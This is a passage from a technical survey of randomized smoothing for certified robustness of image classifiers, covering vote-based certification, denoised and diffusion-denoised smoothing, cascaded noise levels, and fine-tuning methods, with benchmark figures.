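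An analyst can also raise the failure probability above α without noticing. Suppose 100,000 votes give a p_low just below 1/2, and the analyst draws 100,000 more and tries again. Voráček explains that the first test already allows a failure probability of α, so adding a second can push the total above α. The analyst has to split α between the attempts beforehand or use a bound designed for continuous checking.

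### The ideal classifier and the deployed vote

The certificate describes g, but nobody can run g, for the same reason that nobody can compute p_A. A deployed system instead takes a vote over a finite number of noisy copies. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) objects that this vote is random. At a point where two classes are exactly tied, the answer varies between calls, no matter how many copies the system uses.

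The difference also matters inside the certified radius. In the hummingbird example, a perturbation of length 1.14 is just within that radius, but it can lower the probability of the correct class to 52%. g still returns the correct class, while a plain majority vote over 100 noisy copies would be wrong about 36% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues therefore give a second procedure, PREDICT, for everyday use. It runs f on n noisy copies and compares the counts of the two leading classes. If a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, with probability at most α, PREDICT returns the leader. Otherwise it abstains. PREDICT can use the same sample to find the leader and test its lead because Hung and Fithian proved that counting both directions corrects for the bias from picking the leader after seeing the counts, for any number of classes. The probability that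 PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) is at most α.

On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images and was correct on 65% when it used n = 100 copies. It abstained on 4% and was correct on 68% with 1,000 copies, and abstained on 1% and was correct on 69% with 10,000. Going from 100 to 10,000 copies therefore reduced abstentions by 11 percentage points, but about seven of those points were images that g misclassifies. On 2019 hardware, a prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and 15 seconds with 10,000, while a certificate took 110 seconds.

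Those are rates on ordinary images, and an attacker can raise them by choosing a perturbation slightly shorter than R that leaves the right class barely ahead. With 100 copies and two contending classes, PREDICT returns an answer only if the leading class gets at least 67 votes. In the worst case for the hummingbird image, a perturbation of length 1.0 leaves the right class with 63% of the probability, and PREDICT abstains about 78% of the time. At length 1.14 it almost always abstains. The certificate still holds because g's answer hasn't changed, but the user gets no answer. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, warn that abstaining passes the case to a fallback such as a human operator, and that an attacker can overload the fallback on purpose.

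More copies make such abstentions rarer. A developer can also certify a smaller radius within which the class keeps a large lead, as Cohen and colleagues suggest. For the hummingbird image, the class keeps at least 75% of the probability within a radius of 0.81, where PREDICT with 100 copies returns an answer about 97% of the time.

A random vote is also vulnerable to repeated attempts. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer. At α = 0.001, PREDICT allows up to a 0.1% chance of a wrong answer on each try. At that maximum rate, a thousand tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one wrong answer. They collected 100,000 votes for each CIFAR-10 test image, shuffled them into groups, and treated each group's majority as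 one answer. For every group size they tried, including 100, accuracy fell with repeated attempts and ended below that of a system that reuses the same noise every time.

Reusing the noise stops this attack, but the guarantee assumes, as Zargarbashi and colleagues state, that the system draws fresh noise for every query and that the attacker doesn't know it when choosing the perturbation. An attacker who knows the fixed noise can look for an image on which the vote with that noise goes wrong. Lucas and colleagues found in tests that gradient-based attacks did about equally well against fixed and fresh noise once the vote used about five copies, which is reassuring but not a proof.

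Randomness in the vote can also hinder attacks. Maho and colleagues ran three attacks that see only the final label against smoothed ImageNet classifiers, and found that votes over fewer copies resisted them better, because unstable answers near the boundary disrupt the search. The attacks needed perturbations at least 30 times the certified radius. This gap probably reflects weak attacks more than a loose certificate, since the gradient-based attack of Cohen and colleagues succeeded within twice the radius on about half of the images it tried.

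### Whether this counts as a proof

CERTIFY can issue a false certificate, which a sound deterministic verifier never does, and two runs on the same image will usually return slightly different radii. One may reasonably object that such a certificate isn't a proof of robustness in the usual sense.

The theorem that turns a probability into a radius has an ordinary proof. Only its premise, that p_A is at least p_low, is statistical, and making that premise nearly certain reduces the radius only slightly. With 99,000 votes out of 100,000, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a trillion shrinks the radius from 1.145 to about 1.12. The largest certifiable radius, which requires unanimous votes, shrinks more, from 3.81σ to 3.45σ. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α. The uncertainty comes from noise that the defender draws,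 so an attacker cannot increase it by choosing a clever input.

Some kinds of smoothing allow the vote to be counted exactly, which makes the guarantee certain. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) gives the base classifier one vertical band of the image at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 such bands, so 32 runs count every possible vote. Gaussian noise has too many possible values to enumerate this way, so the vote has to be estimated.

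The objection is stronger when it concerns the deployed vote. Lowering α in CERTIFY makes the statement about g more certain, but the system in use still errs or abstains at a rate that depends on how many noisy copies it uses. A small α also doesn't protect against a faulty random number generator or a mistake in the counting code.

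## Putting a denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier

Smoothing can certify a large radius only if the base classifier keeps predicting the same class under noise, and most pretrained classifiers don't. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) tested this by smoothing an unmodified ResNet-50 trained on clean ImageNet photographs. Only 4% of test images could be certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 52% for the same architecture trained on noisy images. The original network classifies about three quarters of clean photographs correctly, but its smoothed version was correct on only 12% at σ = 0.25, so most of the loss came from the noise itself.

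Retraining solves this, but it isn't always possible. A company that runs an image-recognition service may not want to maintain a second, robust model, and a customer can't retrain a model whose weights are secret. Salman and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it.

### Why the theorem still holds

Write h for the pretrained classifier and D for the denoiser. Because the radius theorem holds for any function, the two together can serve as the base classifier,

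f(x + ε) = h( D(x + ε) ),

and CERTIFY runs on it unchanged. The order matters. The attacker's perturbation is already in the image when the defender adds Gaussian noise, and the denoiser receives only the sum.

Attacking the denoiser does not invalidate the certificate. Many earlier defences tried to remove adversarial perturbations by cleaning their inputs, and stronger attacks broke them. In denoised smoothing, the denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added. The perturbation may survive the cleaning or even mislead the denoiser on some copies, but the proof already assumes the worst function consistent with the votes, so it covers these failures. A poor denoiser lowers p_A, which means smaller radii and more abstentions, but it does not produce additional false certificates.

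### Training a denoiser for a classifier

Salman and colleagues compared two objectives for training denoisers. The usual one, reconstruction, minimizes the average of ‖D(x + ε) − x‖², the squared distance between the cleaned image and the original. It needs neither labels nor a classifier. But it weights all pixels equally, so a denoiser can achieve a low error while removing the bit of texture that distinguishes two breeds of dog.

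The stability objective trains the denoiser to preserve the classifier's prediction. It minimizes the cross-entropy (a standard measure of classification error) between the classifier's output on D(x + ε) and h(x), the class the classifier assigns to the clean image. The training signal passes back through the classifier but updates only the denoiser. Using the true labels instead of h(x) gave about the same results. On ImageNet, training with this objective from scratch took too much computation, so the group trained for reconstruction first and then fine-tuned for stability. On four graphics processors, the first stage took about 9 hours and the second about 40. Each noise level needed its own denoiser.

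Passing the signal back through the classifier requires access to its weights, which is called the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the defender can only submit images and see the outputs. For this setting, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser on a surrogate, a different classifier whose weights they had, and hoped it would also work with the hidden one. When the hidden classifier was a ResNet-50, the surrogates were the smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, using the best noise level for each radius.

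| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 32 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoiser, black-box | 48 | 31 | 19 | 12 | 4 |
| Denoiser, white-box | 50 | 33 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Classifier retrained on noise | 62 | 52 | 45 | 39 | 29 |

On ImageNet, losing access to the weights lowered certified accuracy by only about two points, though the surrogates were closely related to the hidden network. The drop was larger on CIFAR-10, where at radius 0.25 the white-box denoiser reached 56% and the black-box one 45%, compared with 7% for no denoiser and 59% for retraining. The larger gap is between the denoisers and retraining on ImageNet, and it widens as the noise increases.

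The stability-trained denoisers also produced worse-looking images than denoisers trained only on reconstruction. One denoised image of an elephant had strange artifacts, for example. Such images still led to better certificates than the smoother ones, because only the classifier's predictions affect the certificate.

### Certifying commercial vision services

The black-box version works on models the defender can't inspect. Salman and colleagues tried it on the image-labelling services of Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai. They used 100 ImageNet images, sent every service 100 noisy copies of each image (σ = 0.25), and took the highest-confidence label as the service's answer. This required 10,000 queries per service for each denoiser.

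On all four services, both kinds of denoiser gave higher certified accuracy than smoothing without one. The stability-trained denoisers generally did best, although they were trained using ResNets rather than the services. With 100 noisy copies per image at this σ, the largest radius that can be certified is only 0.38. Using 1,000 copies on Azure improved the certificates but took ten times as many queries. With 100 test images, each percentage has a standard error of up to five points. The experiment is good evidence that the method can be applied to a model whose internals are hidden, but only weak evidence of how robust the resulting classifier is.

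### Borrowing an image generator as the denoiser

The denoisers of 2020 were small networks trained for this one job. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues replaced them with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing Gaussian noise. Its training images have the form

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. The model receives x_t and t, and learns to predict the noise, which amounts to predicting the clean image. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and works back through the steps. Kyungmin Lee had tried such a model as a denoiser in 2021 and certified 41% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion models of the time weren't good enough.

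Their procedure, diffusion denoised smoothing, uses an existing diffusion model and an existing classifier and trains neither:

1. Match the noise. Smoothing produces x + ε with noise level σ. Multiplying this by √a_t shrinks the image as the diffusion model expects and leaves noise of variance a_t·σ². The model expects variance 1 − a_t, so the two agree when σ² = (1 − a_t)/a_t. Find the step t for which this holds.
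2. Rescale the noisy image by √a_t.
3. Run the diffusion model once, at step t, and take its estimate of the clean image. This is one-shot denoising.
4. Give the estimate to the classifier.
5. Repeat with fresh noise, count the votes, and compute the radius as usual.

These diffusion models take pixel values between −1 and 1, which is twice the usual range, so σ = 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1.0 for the model. Then (1 − a_t)/a_t = 1, which gives a_t = 0.5. The ImageNet diffusion model reaches this value at about step 260 of 1,000.

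A pixel with a true value of 0.8 and a noise draw of +0.35 has a noisy value of 1.15, which becomes 1.30 on the model's scale and 0.92 after multiplication by √0.5. The true noise on the model's scale is 0.70. If the model estimates it as 0.65, subtracting √0.5 times that estimate from 0.92 and dividing by √0.5 gives 0.65, or 0.825 on the original scale. The classifier labels the image made of such values, and that label counts as one vote.

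Forgetting the doubling would give a_t = 0.8, so the model would be set for half the actual noise. This mistake would reduce only accuracy. Carlini and colleagues describe an equivalent method that adds noise on the −1 to 1 scale and halves the radius at the end. With that method, forgetting to halve would double every certified radius.

For ImageNet, they combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT, a 305-million-parameter transformer that classifies 88.6% of clean images correctly. The table gives certified accuracy (%) on 1,000 images at each ℓ2 radius.

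| σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The best earlier certified accuracies, all from classifiers trained for smoothing, were 57% at radius 0.5 and 44.6% at 1.0. The diffusion denoiser and pretrained classifier, neither trained for smoothing, beat these by 14 and 10 points. An ensemble in Carlini and colleagues' own comparison did slightly better than their method at radius 1.5 (39.8%) and 2.0 (30.4%), although they describe it as better up to radius 2. At radius 3.0 the ensemble reached 23.4%, well ahead of the diffusion method.

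It remains a common reference point. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* builds its base classifiers this way. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports beating every ImageNet method in its comparison except those that use diffusion models, for which it gives the same 54.3% and 29.5%.

### How much of the gain belongs to the denoiser

BEiT is a much stronger classifier than the ResNet-50 in the earlier experiments, and it was trained on a larger image collection than ImageNet. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, separated the classifier's effect from the denoiser's by putting the same diffusion model in front of a standard ResNet-50. Their certified accuracy was 49.0% at radius 0.5 and 33.0% at 1.0, compared with the 33% and 14% that Salman and colleagues had reached with the same architecture and number of noisy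 copies. At radius 0.5, then, the better denoiser accounts for about 16 points of the improvement and the better classifier for another 22.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned BEiT on noisy images and smoothed it without a denoiser. It certified 70.2% at 0.5 and 51.8% at 1.0, almost the same as the unmodified BEiT with a diffusion denoiser in front. The main benefit of the diffusion model is that it avoids this fine-tuning, which is still very useful to someone who already has a finished classifier.

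The CIFAR-10 experiments of Carlini and colleagues also show the effect of extra data. A transformer pretrained on a large outside collection certified 63.0% at radius 0.5, and a Wide-ResNet that had seen only CIFAR-10 certified 55.7%. They attribute the difference to the transformer's greater tolerance of the slightly odd images that denoising produces. (Brief fine-tuning on denoised images closed it.)

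### Why training on many noise levels helped

A diffusion model that runs only once is just a denoiser, so it isn't obvious why it should beat a denoiser trained only for the noise level in use. To investigate this, Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise. The table gives the same classifier's accuracy on images that each model denoised in one step.

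| Noise during training | Test at σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the level in the test | 79.0 | 60.1 | 35.5 |
| These three levels together | 81.6 | 68.1 | 43.0 |
| All levels from 0 to 1 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 46.0 |
| Full diffusion range | 85.5 | 72.3 | 44.8 |

The models trained at a single noise level scored 6 to 12 points below the standard diffusion model, even at the level they were trained on. They also did poorly at other levels, and the one trained at σ = 0.25 fell to 16% at σ = 0.5. Carlini and colleagues don't explain why training across noise levels helps. Perhaps what a model learns about edges and textures from lightly noised images is still useful when the noise is heavy. The broader training also lets one model cover every σ.

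### One step or many

Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did better on the one-shot estimates than on images cleaned by running the full sequence from step t, even though diffusion models make their best pictures over hundreds of small steps. The one-shot estimates are blurry but mostly faithful, while the full sequence gives sharp images whose details are often wrong.

This is because at each step the model estimates the clean image, mixes this estimate with the current noisy one, and adds fresh random noise. The first noisy image already contains all the information about x that the model will ever get, and adding more noise can only destroy some of it. In a related result, Zhang and colleagues proved that if the model predicts the noise accurately, the one-shot output is close to the average of all clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how probable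 they are.

Suppose a noisy copy is 60% likely to show a dog and 40% likely to show a cat. The average is a blurred animal that looks somewhat more like a dog, and a good classifier will usually call it a dog. The random sequence produces one sharp animal, which is a cat 40% of the time, so the denoiser's random choice in effect determines the label. If every copy were like this, the random sequence would give a p_A of about 0.6 and a radius of only 0.25σ.

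If the fresh noise is the problem, a denoising sequence without it should do better, and it did. Carlini and colleagues tried the EDM sampler, which works back through the noise levels deterministically in 18 steps, using 35 runs of the diffusion model. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% for the Wide-ResNet and from 50.8% to 54.0% for the transformer. At σ = 0.25, the Wide-ResNet gained 3.7 points and the transformer 1.2. The Wide-ResNet copes worse with blur, so its larger gains suggest that sharpness does help when it doesn't come from random draws. These accuracies are for single denoised images, without certified radii. Certification would need 35 times as many runs of the diffusion model.

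Another remedy, used by a method called DensePure, is to keep the random sequence, run it several times from the same noisy copy, and take the majority class. This again takes several times as much compute.

### Invented detail at high noise

At σ = 1.0 on the usual pixel scale, noise hides most of a photograph, and the denoiser fills in details that are likely given its training images. Carlini and colleagues call this hallucination and suspect that it explains their weak result at radius 3.0. If the denoiser adds features of another class, the classifier is more likely to vote for the wrong class.

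*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) gives a mechanism for some of these errors. A diffusion model may have learned that certain backgrounds go with certain objects, and so restores the wrong object every time. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, the system failed on 43.8% of the test images because no class won more than half of the votes, and on another 7.6% because a wrong class won a majority. Inventing the same wrong object consistently therefore accounts for the smaller share of failures. The larger share includes images on which the noise left nothing to recover, but also any for which the model invented different objects in different copies, since that would split the votes.

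The damage is easier to see on tasks that need more than a class label. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) put one-shot denoising in front of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, and tested the combination on clean images. With noise equivalent to σ = 1.0, the smallest version's classification accuracy fell from 94.9% to 80.6% and its image-retrieval score from 84.5 to 62.0. The largest version's depth-estimation error rose by 57%. In one picture the denoiser removed a boat, and the map that should have outlined the boat was empty.

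Very light noise, around σ = 0.02, barely harmed clean performance but gave little protection, and one attack cut classification accuracy to 2.2%. Belousov and colleagues tested particular attacks and computed no certificates, so their results are evidence about what the denoiser does to an image, not about certified radii.

Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, try to limit invention by letting the denoiser consult the input repeatedly. Their process starts from pure noise. At each step the diffusion model predicts a clean image, and the algorithm moves this prediction part of the way towards the real input. The noise that the sequence adds anyway then hides most of what the move revealed. Every consultation uses up part of a fixed budget, by a rule from differential privacy: looks at the input through noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on reveal as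 much as a single look through σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

Querying the input twice at noise level 1.41 therefore uses as much of the budget as querying it once at 1.0. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops querying the input, and the usual radius formula holds for σ.

Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested each method with an unchanged BEiT on 250 ImageNet images, measuring the share classified correctly and certified at any radius above zero. One-shot denoising reached 62.0% at σ = 1.0, 38.4% at 1.5 and 26.8% at 2.0. The guided version, finishing with a one-shot estimate, reached 61.2%, 44.8% and 31.2%. So guidance helps only under very heavy noise, and the sizes of the gains are uncertain because the standard errors are about three points. DensePure with five votes did about as well. Shpilevskiy and colleagues also note that a guided denoiser can still invent details, and might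 turn a blurry dog into a detailed cat.

### Letting each image have its own noise level

The figures 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 29.5% at radius 2.0 come from different classifiers. The first uses σ = 0.25 and certifies nothing at radius 2.0, while the second uses σ = 1.00 and certifies 50.0% at radius 0.5. Jeong and Shin object that anyone who draws a curve through the best value at each radius is assuming that the right σ for each image is already known.

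Their system, cascaded smoothing, chooses σ automatically. It votes first at the largest σ and returns any class that wins more than half of the votes. If no class does, it votes again at the next smaller σ, and it abstains only if every level fails. It uses the same diffusion model and classifier at every level.

Jeong and Shin's theorem allows for perturbations that change the choice of σ, which had invalidated earlier schemes of this kind. Suppose the cascade stops at level σ_k. The perturbation must be too small to overturn the vote there, and also too small to hand a majority to some other class at any of the heavier levels it passed through. The certified radius is the smallest of

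- σ_k · Φ⁻¹(p_A), for the level where it stopped, and
- σ_j · Φ⁻¹(1 − q_j), for each heavier level j, where q_j is an upper bound on the vote share of the strongest other class.

For example, suppose an image gets 45% of the votes for "dog" and 30% for "wolf" at σ = 1.0, so the cascade moves on to σ = 0.5, where "dog" wins with 95%. The second vote alone would certify a radius of 0.82. But a perturbation of length 0.52 could give "wolf" a majority at σ = 1.0, so the certified radius is 0.52.

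On ImageNet, with a classifier that gets 85.2% of clean images right, smoothing at σ = 1.0 alone reduced accuracy to 30.6%. A cascade over σ = 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25 raised accuracy to 69.0%, and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.6%. The cascade works only if failures at the higher noise levels produce split votes, because a confident error at σ = 1.0 ends the process before the more accurate levels are tried.

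Jeong and Shin therefore fine-tuned the denoiser and kept the classifier fixed. One part of the training rewards confidence in the right class. The other finds pairs of noisy copies that lead to the same wrong class and pushes one of the two predictions away from it. Clean accuracy rose to 72.5%, and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rose to 14.1%. But the compromise remains. At radius 0.5 the tuned cascade certifies 44.0%, while plain diffusion denoising at σ = 0.25 certifies 61.4% with the same classifier and has a clean accuracy of 78.8%.

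### Adding noise again after denoising

Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to make the votes agree with less computation. Running the diffusion model takes far more computation than running the classifier, so their method, DiffSmooth, denoises each copy once but classifies it several times (21 in the CIFAR-10 tests), adding a small amount of new noise to the cleaned image each time. It then averages the classifier's confidence over these versions and counts the winning class as one vote. All of this happens inside f, after the noise that the certificate depends on has been added, so the theorem still applies.

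DiffSmooth needs a classifier that already handles noise. With a BEiT fine-tuned on noisy images, it certified 77.2% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 63.2% at 1.0, 37.6% at 2.0 and 24.8% at 3.0. Diffusion denoising with the standard BEiT had certified 71.1%, 54.3%, 29.5% and 13.1%, so the gain is largest at radius 3.0, where detail invented by the denoiser had done the most damage. The noise added after denoising is essential. Without it, the noise-trained BEiT certified only 60.2% at radius 0.5, less than the standard one, presumably because it was trained on noisy images but received smooth, blurry ones.

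DiffSmooth does not alter the classifier, but it requires one trained on Gaussian noise. Most available pretrained models have not had this training and must be given it first.

### Using the diffusion model as the classifier

Some diffusion models take a class name as input and denoise better when it is correct, so they can be used as classifiers. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, first derived a certificate directly from the smoothness of such a classifier, without voting. Its radius can't exceed 0.39 and averaged 0.156, because the certificate relies on a single slope limit, like the one for raw vote shares.

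They obtained larger radii by adapting the method to noisy inputs and then smoothing it. For each noisy copy, the model first estimates the clean image without a class hint. The algorithm then adds more noise to the copy at many levels, and the model denoises each result once per class, using that class as the hint. The vote goes to the class whose estimates are closest to the first one, measured by a weighted sum of squared distances.

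Chen and colleagues' method certified 82.2% of 512 CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 38.2% at 1.0. Carlini and colleagues reached 76.7%, 63.0% and 32.1% with a separate classifier trained on a larger outside dataset. Chen and colleagues used no outside data and only 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, they certified 38.3% at radius 0.5, compared with 30.7% for diffusion denoising followed by a small classifier trained without extra data. Neither ImageNet figure is comparable with results on full-size photographs.

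The approach requires very heavy computation, because the number of network runs is the product of the number of noisy copies, noise levels and classes. The best CIFAR-10 figures take at least 100 million runs per image. The approach also serves a different purpose from denoised smoothing. It certifies a new classifier made from a diffusion model, limited to the classes that model was trained on, and provides no guarantee for a classifier someone already uses.

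## What training or fine-tuning the classifier adds

Diffusion denoised smoothing leaves the classifier exactly as it was, which is convenient but gives up some certified accuracy. A developer who has the weights and some labelled images can usually do better. The options differ in how much of the model they touch:

- Train the whole network from scratch on noisy images.
- Do the same with noisy adversarial examples, chosen to mislead the smoothed classifier.
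- Take a finished classifier and fine-tune all of its weights, usually on denoised images.
- Freeze the weights and train a small added module.
- Change nothing and rely on the denoiser.

None of these options restricts the architecture, but all except the last change what the classifier computes, and nearly all require access to its weights. The certificate then applies to the changed model. A hospital that has validated a diagnostic classifier can keep it and add a denoiser in front, whereas fine-tuning produces a new classifier. Removing an added module restores the original classifier exactly, but while the module is attached, the outputs can differ from the original's, even on clean images.

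### Training on noise from the start

Gaussian noise training, which Cohen and colleagues used in 2019, adds fresh noise to every training image at the σ that the smoothed classifier will use, and keeps the correct label. It aims to raise the share of noisy copies that f classifies correctly, but a single vote is either right or wrong, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The usual substitute, described in *Certifying Adapters* (Deng, Hong and colleagues, 2024), is ordinary cross-entropy training, which maximizes the average logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class over noisy copies. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so this training raises a lower bound on the average probability, which is a softened version of the vote share.

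In 2019, Salman, Yang and colleagues went further by attacking the smoothed classifier g during training. For each image, they draw a few noise vectors and search within a small ℓ2 ball for the shifted image that gives the correct class the lowest average probability over those vectors. They then train f on noisy copies of that shifted image. The attack has to target g because a perturbation that fools f on a clean image often has no effect once noise is added. Keeping the correct class ahead at the worst nearby point usually requires a larger lead at x itself, and the certificate is based on that lead.

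On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy from 61% to 67.4% at radius 0.25 and from 22% to 38.3% at radius 1.0, according to figures that Carlini and colleagues collected. Extra training data raised these results to 74.9% and 39.6%. Six other methods followed between 2020 and 2022. One rewards the network for giving the same prediction on different noisy copies of an image, and another trains directly for a larger radius. Without extra data, all six reached between 37.2% and 39.8% at radius 1.0.

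### Why denoised images are unfamiliar

A pretrained classifier behind a denoiser faces a different problem. It no longer sees noise, but it doesn't see ordinary photographs either. If ε is the true noise, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and ε̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of it, the one-shot denoised image is

x + σ(ε − ε̂).

The classifier receives the clean image plus the estimation error multiplied by σ. This error produces blur and invented details that are rare in the classifier's training images. Such a difference between training inputs and the inputs in use is called covariate shift.

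Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, measured how much denoised images differ from the originals, using 3,000 random CIFAR-10 images. They added noise to each image, denoised it once, and computed its distance from the original using the ℓ2 norm and LPIPS. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images and is meant to reflect how different they look to people. Both distances grew with the noise level σ, though the denoised images were still much closer to the originals than the noisy ones were.

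This shows that the denoiser makes mistakes, but not that its outputs are unlike the images the classifier was trained on. A sharp picture of a different dog would be far from the original by both measures and could still look like a training image. A better test is to train the classifier on denoised images and see whether it improves.

### Fine-tuning on denoised images

Carlini and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the classifier on CIFAR-10. They added noise to the training images, denoised them in one step, and trained the classifier on the results with the correct labels. They kept the diffusion model fixed. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent on all 10,000 test images, with 100,000 noisy copies of each.

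| Classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, unchanged | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Vision transformer, unchanged | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

At radius 0.25, fine-tuning raised certified accuracy from 76.7% to 79.3% for the vision transformer and from 70.6% to 76.7% for the Wide-ResNet. Both gains are larger than sampling error would explain, since the standard error with this many test images is at most half a point. The Wide-ResNet gained more at every radius, and by radius 0.75 it was more accurate than the transformer, which has more than twice as many parameters and was pretrained on far more images. This supports the covariate-shift explanation, because the classifier that was less accurate on denoised images improved more when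 trained on them.

### Searching for the worst denoising errors

Hedayatnia and colleagues argue that random noise rarely produces the denoising errors that do the most harm, so they look for those errors deliberately. For each training image they

1. draw a random noise vector, add it to the image, denoise the result and classify it;
2. compute how each noise value affects the classification loss, passing the gradient back through the diffusion model;
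3. move every noise value a small step (0.1 on CIFAR-10, 0.05 on ImageNet) in the direction that raises the loss;
4. denoise again with the altered noise, and train the classifier on the result with the correct label.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 lengthens training, so the experiments on both datasets used a single step. The search happens only in training. Certification uses ordinary random noise, so the radius formula still holds.

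On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 23.0% for the unchanged classifier, 42.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images and 46.6% after fine-tuning on the harder ones. At radius 0.25, both kinds of fine-tuning gave 69.6%. On ImageNet, the figures at radius 1.0 were 54%, 59% and 64%, but the test used only 100 images, so each percentage point is one image. At radius 2.0, ImageNet accuracy was 39% after ordinary fine-tuning and 40% after fine-tuning on the harder images, a difference of one image.

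The gain may come from adversarial training rather than from handling covariate shift. Adding 0.1 to a noise value has the same effect as adding 0.1σ to the pixel instead, so the procedure is also adversarial training on perturbed images. It is much like the 2019 method with a denoiser added, and that method had already improved certificates without one.

### Leaving out the images that the denoiser ruined

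Under heavy noise, a denoised training image may no longer show its original subject. If a picture labelled "dog" comes out of the denoiser as a cat, fine-tuning on it teaches the classifier to call that cat a dog. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) try to leave such images out of fine-tuning.

One training method makes several denoised copies of each training image (four on CIFAR-10, two on ImageNet) and trains only on those that the current classifier labels correctly. If the classifier gets them all wrong, the method keeps the copy for which it assigns the highest probability to the right class. The selection is repeated at every training step because the classifier may learn to recognize images that it couldn't at first. A second part of the training perturbs the denoised copies to push the classifier's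 predictions away from their average, and penalizes the resulting change. This part applies only to images for which the classifier labels every denoised copy correctly.

The selection can't distinguish a ruined image from a readable one that the classifier gets wrong. Tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.0 measured how much each part of the method contributes. Ordinary fine-tuning certified 28.1% of the images at radius 1.0. Adding the adversarial part raised this to 31.2%, and also leaving out the misclassified copies raised it to 32.5%. But ordinary accuracy fell from 54.4% to 48.1%, mostly because of the second change. The restriction on the adversarial part is essential, because when Jang and colleagues applied that part to all images, accuracy fell to 11.2%, about the level of random guessing among ten classes.

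On the full CIFAR-10 test set, the method certified 80.3% of images at radius 0.25 and 39.9% at radius 1.0. The transformer that Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned in the ordinary way certified 79.3% and 35.5% at the same radii.

### Training a small module instead

On ImageNet, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a technique from language models, instead of retraining all of it. A network layer multiplies its input by a large matrix W. LoRA freezes W and adds a trainable correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. In the vision transformer they used, a typical W has 768 rows and 768 columns, or about 590,000 entries, while B and A together have 6,144 for a correction of rank 4. Of the model's 87 million parameters, they trained 0.9 million, most of them in the final classification layer, which they trained directly.

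At σ = 0.5, the average certified radius on ImageNet was 0.896 without fine-tuning, 1.001 with LoRA and 1.013 with full fine-tuning. LoRA kept about nine tenths of the gain while training about 1% of the parameters. It only reduced training time from 11.2 to 8.4 GPU-days, because every training image still has to pass through the diffusion model and the classifier. Jeong and Shin's fine-tuning of the denoiser took 32 GPU-days.

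Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, dropped the denoiser altogether and trained small modules on noisy images. They compared three kinds with full fine-tuning of a transformer's 86.6 million parameters:

- LoRA, with 81,000 trained parameters;
- prompts, which are extra learned inputs to each layer, with 929,000;
- adapters, which are small networks inserted between layers, with 3.4 million.

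On ImageNet, the LoRA version, which uses a tiny module to adapt the network to noisy images, reached 61% accuracy at σ = 0.5 and 39% at σ = 1.0. The unmodified pipeline of Carlini and colleagues, which uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and a larger classifier, reached 77% and 60% at the same noise levels.

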